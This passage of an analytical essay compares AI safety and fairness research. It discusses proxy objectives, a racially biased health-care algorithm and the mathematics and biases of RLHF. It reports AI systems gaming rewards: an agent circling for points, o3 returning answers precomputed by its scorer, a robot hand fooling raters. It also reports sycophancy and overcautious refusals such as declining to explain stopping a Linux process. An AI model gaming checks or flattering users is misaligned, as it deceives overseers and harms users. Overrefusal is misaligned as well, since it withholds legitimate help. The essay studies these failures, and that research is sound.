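R and V can agree closely over ordinary behaviour and still differ for the behaviour that maximises R. Amodei and his co-authors imagine a designer who notices that a robot cleans more when it uses more bleach, and therefore rewards it for using bleach. The robot could then earn reward by pouring bleach down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law: when people make a measure a target, it stops being a good measure. A reward can also go wrong because the robot sees only part of the office, because a learned reward function gives some inputs absurdly high scores, or because the agent can tamper with the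 sensor that computes its reward.

Fairness researchers have borrowed their vocabulary from the social sciences. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) starts from constructs, which are things nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a patient's need for care. To measure a construct, a researcher has to choose observable data and make assumptions about how the data relate to it. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting measurements are meaningful and useful. The paper lists seven aspects of it: the measurements should look plausible, cover the whole construct, agree with established measures, avoid picking up other constructs, predict related outcomes, support reasonable hypotheses and have acceptable consequences in use.

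The last of these is unusual for a technical standard, in that a measure can fail it because of how an institution uses the numbers. They also ask for reliability. One scoring system gave a respected New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, which suggests it was measuring something other than his teaching.

Choosing the target variable, the outcome a model learns to predict, often looks like a routine business matter. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) examines how this choice is made. An employer who wants good sales staff may settle for predicting sales figures because those are easy to track. Such a choice can disadvantage a group in three ways: the chosen quality may be unevenly distributed, the records may measure it less accurately for that group, or the available data may predict it less well. If the records are wrong in the same way in the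 training and test data, testing will not reveal the mistake. Passi and Barocas base their account on six months with a company's data science team. They found that people negotiated and adjusted the target throughout a project, but rarely with explicit attention to ethics.

Validity can fail for one group and not another. If N is need, C is the proxy and g is a patient's group, the same value of the proxy means different things when

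E[N | C = c, g = A] ≠ E[N | C = c, g = B]

This inequality can hold before anyone has trained a model. Reward hacking occurs only when a system searches for high scores, and the search may create a gap that was not visible in the data. Apart from this difference, the two vocabularies describe the same kind of failure.

### An algorithm that predicted cost in place of need

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so many health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used.

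Health systems could not easily identify the people who would benefit most from a programme, so they assumed these were the patients with the greatest needs. The developers trained the algorithm to predict which patients would cost the most, using cost as a proxy for need, which was already a proxy for benefit.

Outside researchers can rarely see how such a product works, but Obermeyer and colleagues had its inputs, its objective, its predictions and the patients' later records. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software automatically selected patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for the programme, and doctors considered those above the 55th. The researchers compared the health of patients with the same score, using diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs.

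At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The disparity arose because unequal access to care led health systems to spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Across the whole sample, Black patients cost about 12 percent more than white patients but had 58 percent more active illnesses.

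A made-up case shows why better prediction would not have helped. Suppose a health system spends $3,000 a year on each condition a white patient has and $2,400 on each condition a Black patient has. The programme predicts these costs exactly and admits anyone whose predicted cost is at least $12,000. A white patient qualifies with four conditions, but a Black patient with four conditions costs $9,600 and does not qualify until she has a fifth.

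In the safety vocabulary, using cost to measure need is a wrong objective function. It also fits Amodei and colleagues' definition of an accident, in which designers had one task in mind and the system they deployed for it produced harmful, unexpected results. Yet they list fairness among the subjects they support but set aside to discuss accidents. "Reward hacking" fits less well because the algorithm did not exploit a loophole. Cost was already a worse measure of need for Black patients before the developers trained anything.

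Jacobs and Wallach describe the same case in terms of validity. Cost does not fully capture need because it reflects access to care as well as health. It also reflects something it shouldn't, since Black patients made up only 18 percent of those the algorithm chose, although racial disparities in health would lead one to expect the opposite pattern. Patients with the same predicted cost differed in their actual health, so the measure predicted this related outcome badly. Using it also made existing disparities worse. With this framework, the developers would have looked for each of these problems separately, whereas calling the objective wrong only describes the result.

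According to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, however, cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a reliable, well-measured indicator of how much care people use. That is true if the construct is use, but cost fails the tests that Jacobs and Wallach apply if the construct is need. Someone has to decide what the number is supposed to measure before anyone can check its validity, and that decision is part of Gabriel's normative question.

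Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, come close to a problem statement that both communities could accept. They discuss long-term AI safety alongside "social value misalignment", in which a technology departs from fairness or from what a society wants it to do. The health-care study is one of several examples they give of such misalignment. But Bristow and colleagues observe that "misalignment" can sound like a euphemism when a biased decision affects someone's job prospects or credit score.

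### A better target or a different way of choosing it

The obvious remedy is to predict something closer to need. The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients. Together they developed a new target that combined predicted costs with predicted health. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that this reduced bias by 86 percent on one measure; Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives 84 percent. Software can also help find a better target. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a tool that compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as possible targets, and reports that the tool could find the least biased one from small samples, including one of 1,024 patients (3 percent of the available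 data).

This is impressive evidence for the technical approach, because removing most of the measured bias did not require settling a dispute about justice or giving patients a vote. But the number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, since it counts a mild condition the same as a grave one. It also doesn't show whether the programme should take the sickest patients or those who would benefit most from extra help.

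Health systems also value these programmes partly because they are supposed to save money. An insurer might want to find the most expensive patients, in which case cost is its target and not a bad proxy for need. A patient who thinks the programme should serve the sick would be objecting to the insurer's aim, and a better measure of need would not resolve their disagreement.

The other remedy is therefore to change who sets targets and who answers for them. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020), which discusses the same algorithm, calls for developers to work with the people their systems are likely to affect. It proposes that a rotating panel of such people and experts from several fields investigate the effects of automated decisions, perhaps within a new international regulator. Jacobs and Wallach want people to argue about values openly rather than through competing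 formulas, and cite the dispute over COMPAS. ProPublica showed that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Its maker replied that a high-risk score meant the same probability of rearrest for both groups. Both calculations were correct but relied on different ideas of fairness, and the mathematics made it harder for defendants to take part in the argument.

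A panel would not necessarily have caught the problem with cost. Its members might have asked why the developers chose cost, but they would have needed the hospital's records to learn how much sicker Black patients were at the same score. The two remedies work best together, with a panel deciding what the algorithm should measure and researchers testing whether it measures that.

They differ more over responsibility. After the change of target, the manufacturer still chooses what to predict, and patients still have no say. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) cites Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's charge that alignment's technical focus and its talk of dangers to human survival help developers evade accountability. The health-care case supports a milder version of this charge. The manufacturer cooperated, but only after outsiders with unusual access showed it what was wrong.

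### An agent that never finished the race

Some proxies fail even when there is no serious question about whose values should count. Gabriel describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to maximise its score in the computer game CoastRunners. The agent went in circles, collecting a high score without ever finishing the race. The developers wanted it to finish, and probably no one with a stake in the outcome wanted something else.

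A measurement specialist could say that the score was not a valid measure of racing. But a check on human players' records might well have found nothing wrong, because people who score highly probably tend to finish as well. The difference between scoring and finishing became important when the agent searched for the highest possible score. Safety researchers therefore have reason to study what happens under strong optimisation, as well as checking validity on existing data. Amodei and his co-authors suggest measures that don't require a stakeholder panel, such as combining several rewards, capping the total, or planting deliberate loopholes that raise an alarm when an agent uses them. Another is a second system that looks for situations the agent scores highly but a person would not.

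Most known examples of reward hacking are similarly harmless, and developers can usually fix them by changing the objective. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) acknowledge this in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, but they are worried about much more capable systems. They prove that under certain conditions, a capable enough system pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe, although simple or even random behaviour would be safe. The danger comes from the system's competence, so better training would make it more dangerous.

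According to Marklund and colleagues, this applies to any objective that current industrial methods produce. If they are right, even the fairest panel could write an objective as dangerous as a careless engineer's. This is the best reason for safety researchers to treat the technical question as separate and urgent. Their remedy is to limit what the system can do, and they show that the right limit would both prevent disaster and produce valuable results. But someone would have to set and enforce that limit, which again raises the question of who has the authority to do so.

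### Whether the technical question can come first

Gabriel calls one common view the "simple thesis". It holds that researchers can solve the technical problem in a way that lets people load whatever values they like later. Some who accept it also infer that the philosophical questions can wait. Spelled out, the argument for waiting might run as follows:

1. A method that gets a system to pursue one target reliably will also work for other targets.
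2. Without such a method, agreement about values is useless, because no system will reliably act on it.
3. Researchers can develop the method on targets that nobody disputes, such as finishing a race.
4. People may disagree about values forever, and waiting for them to agree would leave powerful systems unsafe.
5. Researchers should therefore solve the technical problem first and leave the choice of values for later.

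Gabriel doubts that a given method will work equally well for every target. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a total reward, which suits moral theories that tell people to maximise something, such as happiness. It suits rights less well, because a right forbids certain acts even when they would increase the total. Engineers can add constraints to the training, but must specify them fully in advance, and the agent may respect them only approximately. Other moral theories require an agent to understand and weigh reasons. A method developed for targets that can be maximised may therefore make some values much easier to build into an agent than others.

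*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) adds a practical reason: the choice of target can affect which methods are feasible, because the data for different targets vary in cost and reliability. It also points out that aligning a system is hard even when the target is what one individual wants. This is a good reason not to delay technical research until there is a theory of justice, though a method that works for one person's wishes may not work for a society's values.

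Critics of the third premise say that every target involves a choice of values. Gabriel and Ghazavi argue that no technology used on a large scale is neutral, because it makes some outcomes more likely and others less. Having the system learn its values from people doesn't avoid the choice. Developers must still decide whose behaviour it should learn from and whether to leave out people who behave badly, and what people do is not always what they ought to do. Combining many people's preferences doesn't remove these choices either. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites an argument by Baum and Slavkovik that it can merely move them elsewhere.

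A defender of the simple thesis can accept all this and reply that a choice of values need not be controversial, as with the racing agent. But if a few developers see nothing to dispute, that is weak evidence that nobody would. In the case of the health-care algorithm, predicting cost seemed innocuous to the people who chose it, and the patients who had the most reason to object were not involved.

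The second premise is the strongest, since a hospital gains nothing from an agreed definition of need if its software pursues something else. But a perfectly reliable method would also let an insurer pursue the wrong target more effectively. Gabriel distinguishes a minimal aim, tying AI to some plausible set of values and avoiding unsafe outcomes, from the larger aim of aligning it with the best values for a whole society. The case for doing technical work first is much stronger for the minimal aim, because people with very different values can agree on what would be a catastrophe.

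Researchers don't have to wait, because they can work on both questions at once. Companies also release systems long before anyone has answered either question, so the values that the thesis postpones are already in use. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* adds that targets can change over time, so nobody could load the right values once and be finished. It treats alignment as a property relative to a stated target, and researchers can in principle test for that property. This preserves the useful part of the simple thesis, because a team can test whether a model pursues a given target without claiming that the target is right, provided that nobody takes a good result as permission to use the model.

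*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) rejects the division itself, arguing that alignment is neither merely an engineering problem nor a search for the correct values. It borrows a framework from economics in which a principal delegates work to an agent. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) also relates alignment to this framework, and says the real cause of such problems is that one party knows things the other does not. Applied to the care programme, the framework raises the question of who the principal is, since the hospital, the insurer and the patient could each claim that the algorithm should serve them.

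### Whether preferences are the right target

Many technical researchers have tried to avoid choosing values by aligning systems with people's preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, relies on people's comparisons of outputs. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) reject preferences as the target for several reasons. A ranking of options leaves out much of what people mean by their values. Some values may not be comparable on a common scale, so a single score would misrepresent them. The standard theory of rational choice tells agents to maximise the expected satisfaction of their preferences, but it does not say which preferences are morally acceptable, and an agent can be rational without following it.

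Bristow and colleagues also point out that disadvantaged people can learn to expect less. A patient who has often had trouble getting treatment may stop asking for it. A system trained on her requests would then rate her desire for care as low, much as the cost algorithm rated her need as low.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems instead follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a relevant stake negotiate those standards. The proposal therefore addresses both what the target should be and who sets it. It also allows different systems to serve different purposes without agreement on a single moral theory. But someone has to decide who has a relevant stake, and developers still have to turn the agreed standards into something they can train on.

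Later papers develop both points. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that preferences mix values with other things, such as addiction, and that every attempt to correct them relies on moral ideas from outside the theory of preferences. It calls for richer models of what people value and why, and for aligning institutions as well as AI, since companies have learned to exploit people while claiming to serve their preferences. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) accepts that systems should follow values rather than preferences, but argues that the current approach is unlikely to succeed, whether researchers try to build machines that are moral agents or to teach machines a moral framework.

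In the care programme, patients, doctors and insurers might agree that extra help should go to those who would suffer most without it. The developers would then have to find something in the hospital's records that measures such suffering equally well for Black and white patients.

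## Reinforcement learning from human feedback as alignment and as bias mitigation

Chatbot developers have an even vaguer target than the developers of the care programme's algorithm, because no record measures how helpful or harmless an answer is. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) lets them use people's judgments instead. People compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls RLHF the foundational technique of current alignment work and says all the leading laboratories use it. Safety researchers developed it to give machines goals that nobody can write down. Companies soon also used it to stop language models from producing abuse and stereotypes, so alignment and bias mitigation came to depend on the same procedure.

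### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF usually starts with a model that has already learned to continue text. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides the rest of the process into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the original model.

Developers collect feedback by having the model write two answers to the same prompt and asking a rater, often a paid contractor, which is better. Choosing between two answers is easier than writing an ideal answer or a formula for one.

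They then train the reward model, which gives every answer a single score, r. The usual assumption is that a rater's choice depends only on the gap between two scores:

P(A ≻ B) = e^{r(A)} / (e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)})

Here A ≻ B means that the rater prefers A to B. This is the Bradley-Terry model, and chess ratings work in a similar way: the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Training minimises

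L = −Σ ln P(chosen ≻ rejected)

over all the comparisons, which makes the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer answer A to answer B. If d is the gap r(A) − r(B), the predicted share who prefer A is σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^{−d}), and the average loss is −0.6 ln σ(d) − 0.4 ln(1 − σ(d)). This is lowest when σ(d) = 0.6, so

d = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405

Only the difference between the two scores is meaningful, because adding 10 to both would leave every prediction the same. The reward model can therefore show that A is better than B, but not that either is acceptable.

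Finally, developers adjust the language model to get high scores without drifting too far from where it started. They maximise

E_{y∼π}[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model, and KL measures how much their probabilities differ. The weight β sets the price of drifting. Without such a penalty, according to Casper and colleagues, language models often learn to produce nonsense that happens to score well. The best solution is

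π(y) = π₀(y) e^{r(y)/β} / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the starting model is equally likely to give A or B and β is 0.1, the trained model's odds of giving A are e^{0.405/0.1} = 1.5^10, or about 57.7 to 1. It gives A about 98 percent of the time.

A penalty weight of 1 would have kept the raters' 60 to 40 split. With a weight of 0.1, a majority of 55 percent becomes 88 percent. The result also depends on the starting model. If 60 percent of raters preferred A but the starting model gave A only 1 percent of the time, a weight of 0.1 would produce a model that gives A about 37 percent of the time. The penalty that prevents nonsense therefore also preserves habits the model picked up from the internet, and Casper and colleagues note that this is how biases can survive training. Real models choose among a vast number of answers, and training only approximates the formula,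 but a low penalty weight still turns modest preferences into near-certainties.

Developers have since changed parts of the procedure, but someone still has to decide what counts as a better response. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) describes one variant that skips the reward model and trains directly on the comparisons. In another, a language model makes the comparisons, at an estimated tenth of the cost of human raters.

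### Two objections to the same 98 percent

A safety researcher who sees the 98 percent would ask why the 60 percent preferred A. If A only sounded more confident, training has turned a common mistake into one the model makes almost every time. The reward model is a learned proxy for good answers, and a model optimised against it may score well without giving good answers. Casper and colleagues give an example in which raters always recognise that one kind of action is worth 1. Another kind looks worth 10 to them 40 percent of the time and worth nothing otherwise, because they overlook its merits. They mostly choose the first kind, although even their own faulty estimates of the second average 4.

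An ethics researcher would ask who the other 40 percent are. They may share a religion, a dialect or an income bracket, and the trained model will give their preferred answer less than 2 percent of the time. The formula treats their choices as random error around a score that everyone is assumed to share. Yet raters often disagree. In three projects that Casper and colleagues cite, they agreed with each other or with the researchers only 63 to 77 percent of the time.

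*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses what happens when a rater's choice depends on "hidden context", which is information the reward model never sees, such as the rater's identity. In one hypothetical example, a chatbot advises American school pupils on applying to college. A minority of its users are poor and badly need to hear about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. The better-off majority find this information a slight nuisance and prefer answers without it.

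Suppose 80 percent of users are wealthier and lose 1 point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20 percent gain 20 points. Mentioning it raises the average benefit by 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 points. But the comparisons record only which answer people prefer, not how strongly they prefer it. With equal starting probabilities and a penalty weight of 0.1, the odds of mentioning the grant become (0.2/0.8)^10, or about one in a million. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, however many it has.

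Casper and colleagues describe the usual result as "the majority wins". That is right when there are two answers, but with more, the rule is different. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard reward learning ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from the theory of voting:

BC(a) = average over other answers b of P(a ≻ b)

The count also includes the comparison of an answer with itself, which doesn't affect the ranking. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly at random and a reward model that can represent any set of scores.

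Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each of the others 60 percent of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. Answer B beats A 40 percent of the time and C every time, so its count is 0.7. The reward model scores B highest, although 60 percent of raters prefer A. Without C, A would have won. The developers' choice of answers to compare can therefore decide which group's preference prevails, even if nobody cares much about the extra answer.

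Raters could also influence the result by lying. If the 60 percent falsely reported that they preferred C to B, B's count would fall to 0.4 and their favourite would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive to lie. Safety researchers have reason to worry about it because lying can corrupt a training target, and ethics researchers because it gives organised groups more influence than others.

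As a remedy, they propose having the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of one. They tested this on comparisons that Anthropic had collected, in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1 percent of a set of jailbreak prompts. Training on the harmlessness comparisons alone reduced this to 3.7 percent but left the model no better than chance at predicting which answer raters found more helpful. One version of the new method, which ranked answers by nearly the lowest score in each one's range, reduced it to 13.4 percent. Its accuracy on the helpfulness comparisons was 66.2 percent, compared with 68.2 percent for the ordinary model.

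This experiment links the two objections unusually closely, because a method for representing disagreement among raters also made the reward model harder to fool. But the disagreement came from two sets of instructions, not from different groups of people. In the college example, judging answers by their lowest scores might even make things worse, because users disagree about information on the grant and a cautious developer could end up removing it.

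### One technique, two purposes

The modern form of RLHF comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017). Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote it, had also worked on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which lists scalable oversight among its problems. The 2017 paper begins with tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, for which it is hard to write a reward that a robot cannot satisfy in some unwanted way. It connects this difficulty to "misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems", citing Bostrom among others, and says that communicating our real objectives to these systems would be a step towards solving it.

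Christiano and colleagues' main contribution was to make human supervision practical by reducing the time it took. A learning agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than a person could score. They had people compare clips one or two seconds long, at three to five seconds per comparison, and used a reward model trained on those comparisons to score everything else. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. Across their tasks, people judged less than 1 percent of what the agents did. They also found that feedback had to continue during training, or the agent would exploit weaknesses in the learned reward.

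None of these tasks involved a social group, and it mattered little whose idea of a backflip the robot learned. When researchers applied the same technique to language, they had to choose among views on politics, religion, insults and medical advice.

OpenAI had meanwhile tried to change what its models said about such subjects without RLHF. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021), Irene Solaiman and Christy Dennison continued training GPT-3, a large language model, on a small set of answers written to express chosen values. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) reports that they aimed for American English and values based on US and international human rights law, and included toxicity scores in their evaluation. It adds that the values and experience of the people who write and judge the answers are critical in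 this approach.

Writing instructions for such work can easily introduce a preference for one kind of speaker. *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* includes guidelines for making answers "encyclopedic", which ban the first person, feelings, personal experience, contractions and colloquialisms. These rules are sensible for a reference book, but a model trained to follow them learns to favor formal written English over other ways of speaking.

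Alignment and bias mitigation came together as purposes of RLHF in 2022. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They called the goal of predicting the next word on a web page "misaligned" with that of following instructions helpfully and safely. They also wanted the model to meet people's unstated expectations, such as not being biased or toxic. The same year, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, defined an aligned assistant as "helpful, honest, and harmless". Anthropic researchers had written in an earlier paper that a harmless system should not be offensive or discriminatory, so avoiding discrimination had become part of a widely used definition of alignment.

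Bai and colleagues retained the older concern, doubting whether their techniques would keep working as models became more capable, and said they were already seeing the limits of human feedback. A reader of their account would judge RLHF by how well people can supervise machines more capable than themselves. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, by contrast, introduces RLHF after describing how early systems repeated "biased and outright bigoted" material from their training data, which would lead a reader to judge it by what a chatbot says about minorities today.

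### Effects on toxicity, stereotypes and prejudice

Raters preferred the largest version of InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time, and preferred even a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. When Ouyang and colleagues instructed both models to be respectful and gave them prompts likely to elicit abuse, InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs. But it did not improve significantly on two tests of bias, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs. Winogender tests whether a model links pronouns to occupations by gender stereotype. CrowS-Pairs tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to the same sentence about another group.

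One likely reason is that a rater can recognise an insult in a single answer but cannot see a bias that appears only across many. A single story about a male engineer is unobjectionable. If nearly all the engineers in a model's stories are men, the model is biased, but a rater comparing two stories cannot see that. RLHF could even make the bias worse. If raters slightly favoured the stories with men, by 60 to 40, for some unrelated reason, then by the calculation above 98 percent of the engineers would be men. Casper and colleagues mention gender balance as a preference about proportions, and report that RLHF tends to reduce the variety of a model's outputs.

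The raters were an unusual group. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and acknowledged that the procedure aligned the model with the preferences of the contractors and the researchers, not with human values in general. According to Casper and colleagues, about half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and about half were between 25 and 34. They also say OpenAI selected raters partly for agreeing with its researchers. Anthropic reported that 68 percent of its raters were white. Other studies found that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF, but Casper and colleagues say the exact cause is unclear.

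*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023), by Deep Ganguli, Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, reported more encouraging results. The researchers gave models of several sizes three tests of stereotyping and discrimination, with and without an instruction to avoid bias. Models with at least 22 billion parameters could follow the instruction, and they usually followed it better with more RLHF. In one test, the model had to decide whether a law student should get a place on a course. Without the instruction, the largest model favoured white students over otherwise identical Black students by about 3 percentage points. When the researchers added the instruction and had the model reason first, it favoured Black students by about 7 points.

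RLHF had therefore made the models better at following instructions to be fair, which is different from making them fair. The last result also went beyond equal treatment. Instructions to be fair proved unreliable in Karvonen and Marks's more realistic hiring tests.

*AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect* (2024), by Valentin Hofmann, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri and colleagues, tested language models without mentioning race. The researchers gave the models texts in African American English and Standard American English and asked them to judge the speakers. The models were more likely to match speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials, they convicted 68.7 percent of those speakers, compared with 62.1 percent of Standard American English speakers. Training with human feedback improved the models' answers to direct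 questions about Black people but left the prejudice against the dialect in place. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that this training widened the gap between open and hidden bias.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, studied how a gap between explicit and implicit bias might arise. They compared versions of Llama 3, Meta's open model, with and without the training meant to align it. They used 9,232 prompts in matched pairs. In one pair, the explicit prompt asked how far the model agreed that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet", and the implicit prompt asked the model to match the words itself. Other pairs used words for guilt or bad character. Agreement with the explicit statements fell from 49.6 percent before alignment to 8.1 percent after. In the implicit test, the share of answers that linked "black" with the negative words rose from 64.1 to 91.4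 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from random matching.

Sun and colleagues suspected that the aligned model was representing "black" as a colour and so did not apply whatever it had learned about avoiding racism. To check, they copied a smaller model's activations for the word into a question that asked whether a blank referred to race or colour. After alignment, the copied activations pushed the answer towards colour, almost exactly as they did when the prompt stated that the words were colours. Before alignment, the answer leaned slightly towards race. They then inserted activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" into the implicit test, and biased answers fell from 97.3 to 71.2 percent.

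Ravfogel and colleagues tried to make models fairer by removing information about gender, whereas the model in Sun and colleagues' experiment did better when it had more information about race. The results are compatible, because a classifier that does not need an attribute may be fairer without it, while a model trained to avoid racist answers has to recognise that a question involves race.

If the model really reads "black" as a colour, the increase to 91.4 percent may partly reflect the colour's traditional association with evil and death rather than beliefs about Black people. When Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the aligned model linked the Black names with negative words only 38.5 percent of the time, less often than random matching would. The dialect study does not have this ambiguity, so it is stronger evidence of hidden prejudice. Neither result completely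 isolates the effect of RLHF, because Llama's alignment training combined several methods.

The evidence fits how RLHF works. RLHF reduces what raters can see and dislike, such as slurs and open endorsement of stereotypes, but has a much weaker effect on differences that appear only when someone compares many answers. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured Black and female applicants, so the remaining differences need not favour the groups people expect.

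### Flattery and gamed scores

According to the safety objection, models will learn to please raters instead of serving them. One example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever a user believes. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite research in which models did much worse at simple arithmetic after a user claimed that 1 + 1 = 956446. They also cite evidence that people and reward models sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one. In 2023 Casper and colleagues thought RLHF could amplify sycophancy, but they were unsure how much of it RLHF caused, since models without such training are sycophantic too.

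Clearer evidence came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that unintentionally made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. Automated evaluations and trials with users had looked good, and OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly wrong.

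Later that year Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues tested 11 leading models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. The models endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. A company that trains on such ratings will therefore reward sycophancy despite these effects.

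Sycophancy concerns both communities, for different reasons. Safety researchers see it as an early, mild case of a system influencing the people who are supposed to correct it, while ethics researchers see it as a way of keeping users happy that harms both the users and the people they have wronged, who don't get to rate the system's responses.

Models can also game scores that involve no human approval. In June 2025 METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at research-engineering tasks. When asked to make a program faster, for example, it found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated. When METR asked the model whether such behaviour matched what users wanted, it said no, so the problem was not ignorance of people's preferences.

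This kind of cheating probably comes more from training on tasks that software scores automatically than from RLHF. It supports the general worry about optimising any proxy, but it is weaker evidence against human feedback. People who read the program might have noticed the trick, though Casper and colleagues report that people often miss security flaws in code written with a model's help. Casper and colleagues also describe a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to move into the raters' line of sight, where it looked successful because they saw only a flat image.

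### The critiques compared

Casper and colleagues wrote mainly for safety researchers and engineers. They separated faults that better practice could fix from fundamental ones that would require another method or other safeguards. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues, who include Roel Dobbe, drew on philosophy and system safety to ask whether RLHF is a suitable way to make AI ethical at all. They summarise Casper and colleagues' findings but describe them as covering only the technical side of training. Casper and colleagues cite Dobbe when they say that a system cannot be aligned with groups whose views conflict.

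| Fault | Casper and colleagues | Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One score for people who disagree | Fundamental: the majority wins | No uncontroversial set of values to aim at |
| Sycophancy | RLHF can amplify it | Helpfulness taken to an extreme |
| Jailbreaks | Better average behaviour may hide bad worst cases | Users can get round the safeguards |
| Raters' working conditions | Low pay for distressing work | Insecure work and pressure to please employers |
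| Tasks too hard for people to judge | Fundamental | Not a main objection |
| Seeking power, or learning a wrong goal from correct rewards | Fundamental | Not a main objection |
| Vague criteria | Brief mention of how instructions are chosen | Central |
| Users mistaking a model for a person | Not a main objection | Central |
| Spread of dominant groups' values and language | Brief mention of a narrow range of political views | Central |

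The faults that both papers identify mostly concern the raters and what happens to their judgments. The faults that only Casper and colleagues emphasise become more serious as systems become more capable. For example, they cite a study in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries of passages. People who cannot judge a summary will have more trouble judging work that no human could have done. The faults that Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues add would remain even if every rater were careful and nothing exploited the reward model.

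Bai and colleagues deliberately let their raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues object that such vague criteria leave a company's standards to the guesses of people who may know little about research on the harms of language models. They also say that asking which of two answers is less harmful accepts some harm from the start. The mathematics supports this objection, because a reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between scores, so if both answers were dangerous, the less dangerous one would still get the higher reward. A developer can avoid this by adding refusals to the comparisons or by setting separate limits.

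Refusals also cause problems. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues give the examples of a model that won't tell a story about a trans person or explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program. The Linux refusal is a nuisance, but refusing to tell the story treats trans people as an unsuitable subject. A safety team that counted only harmful answers would record both refusals as successes.

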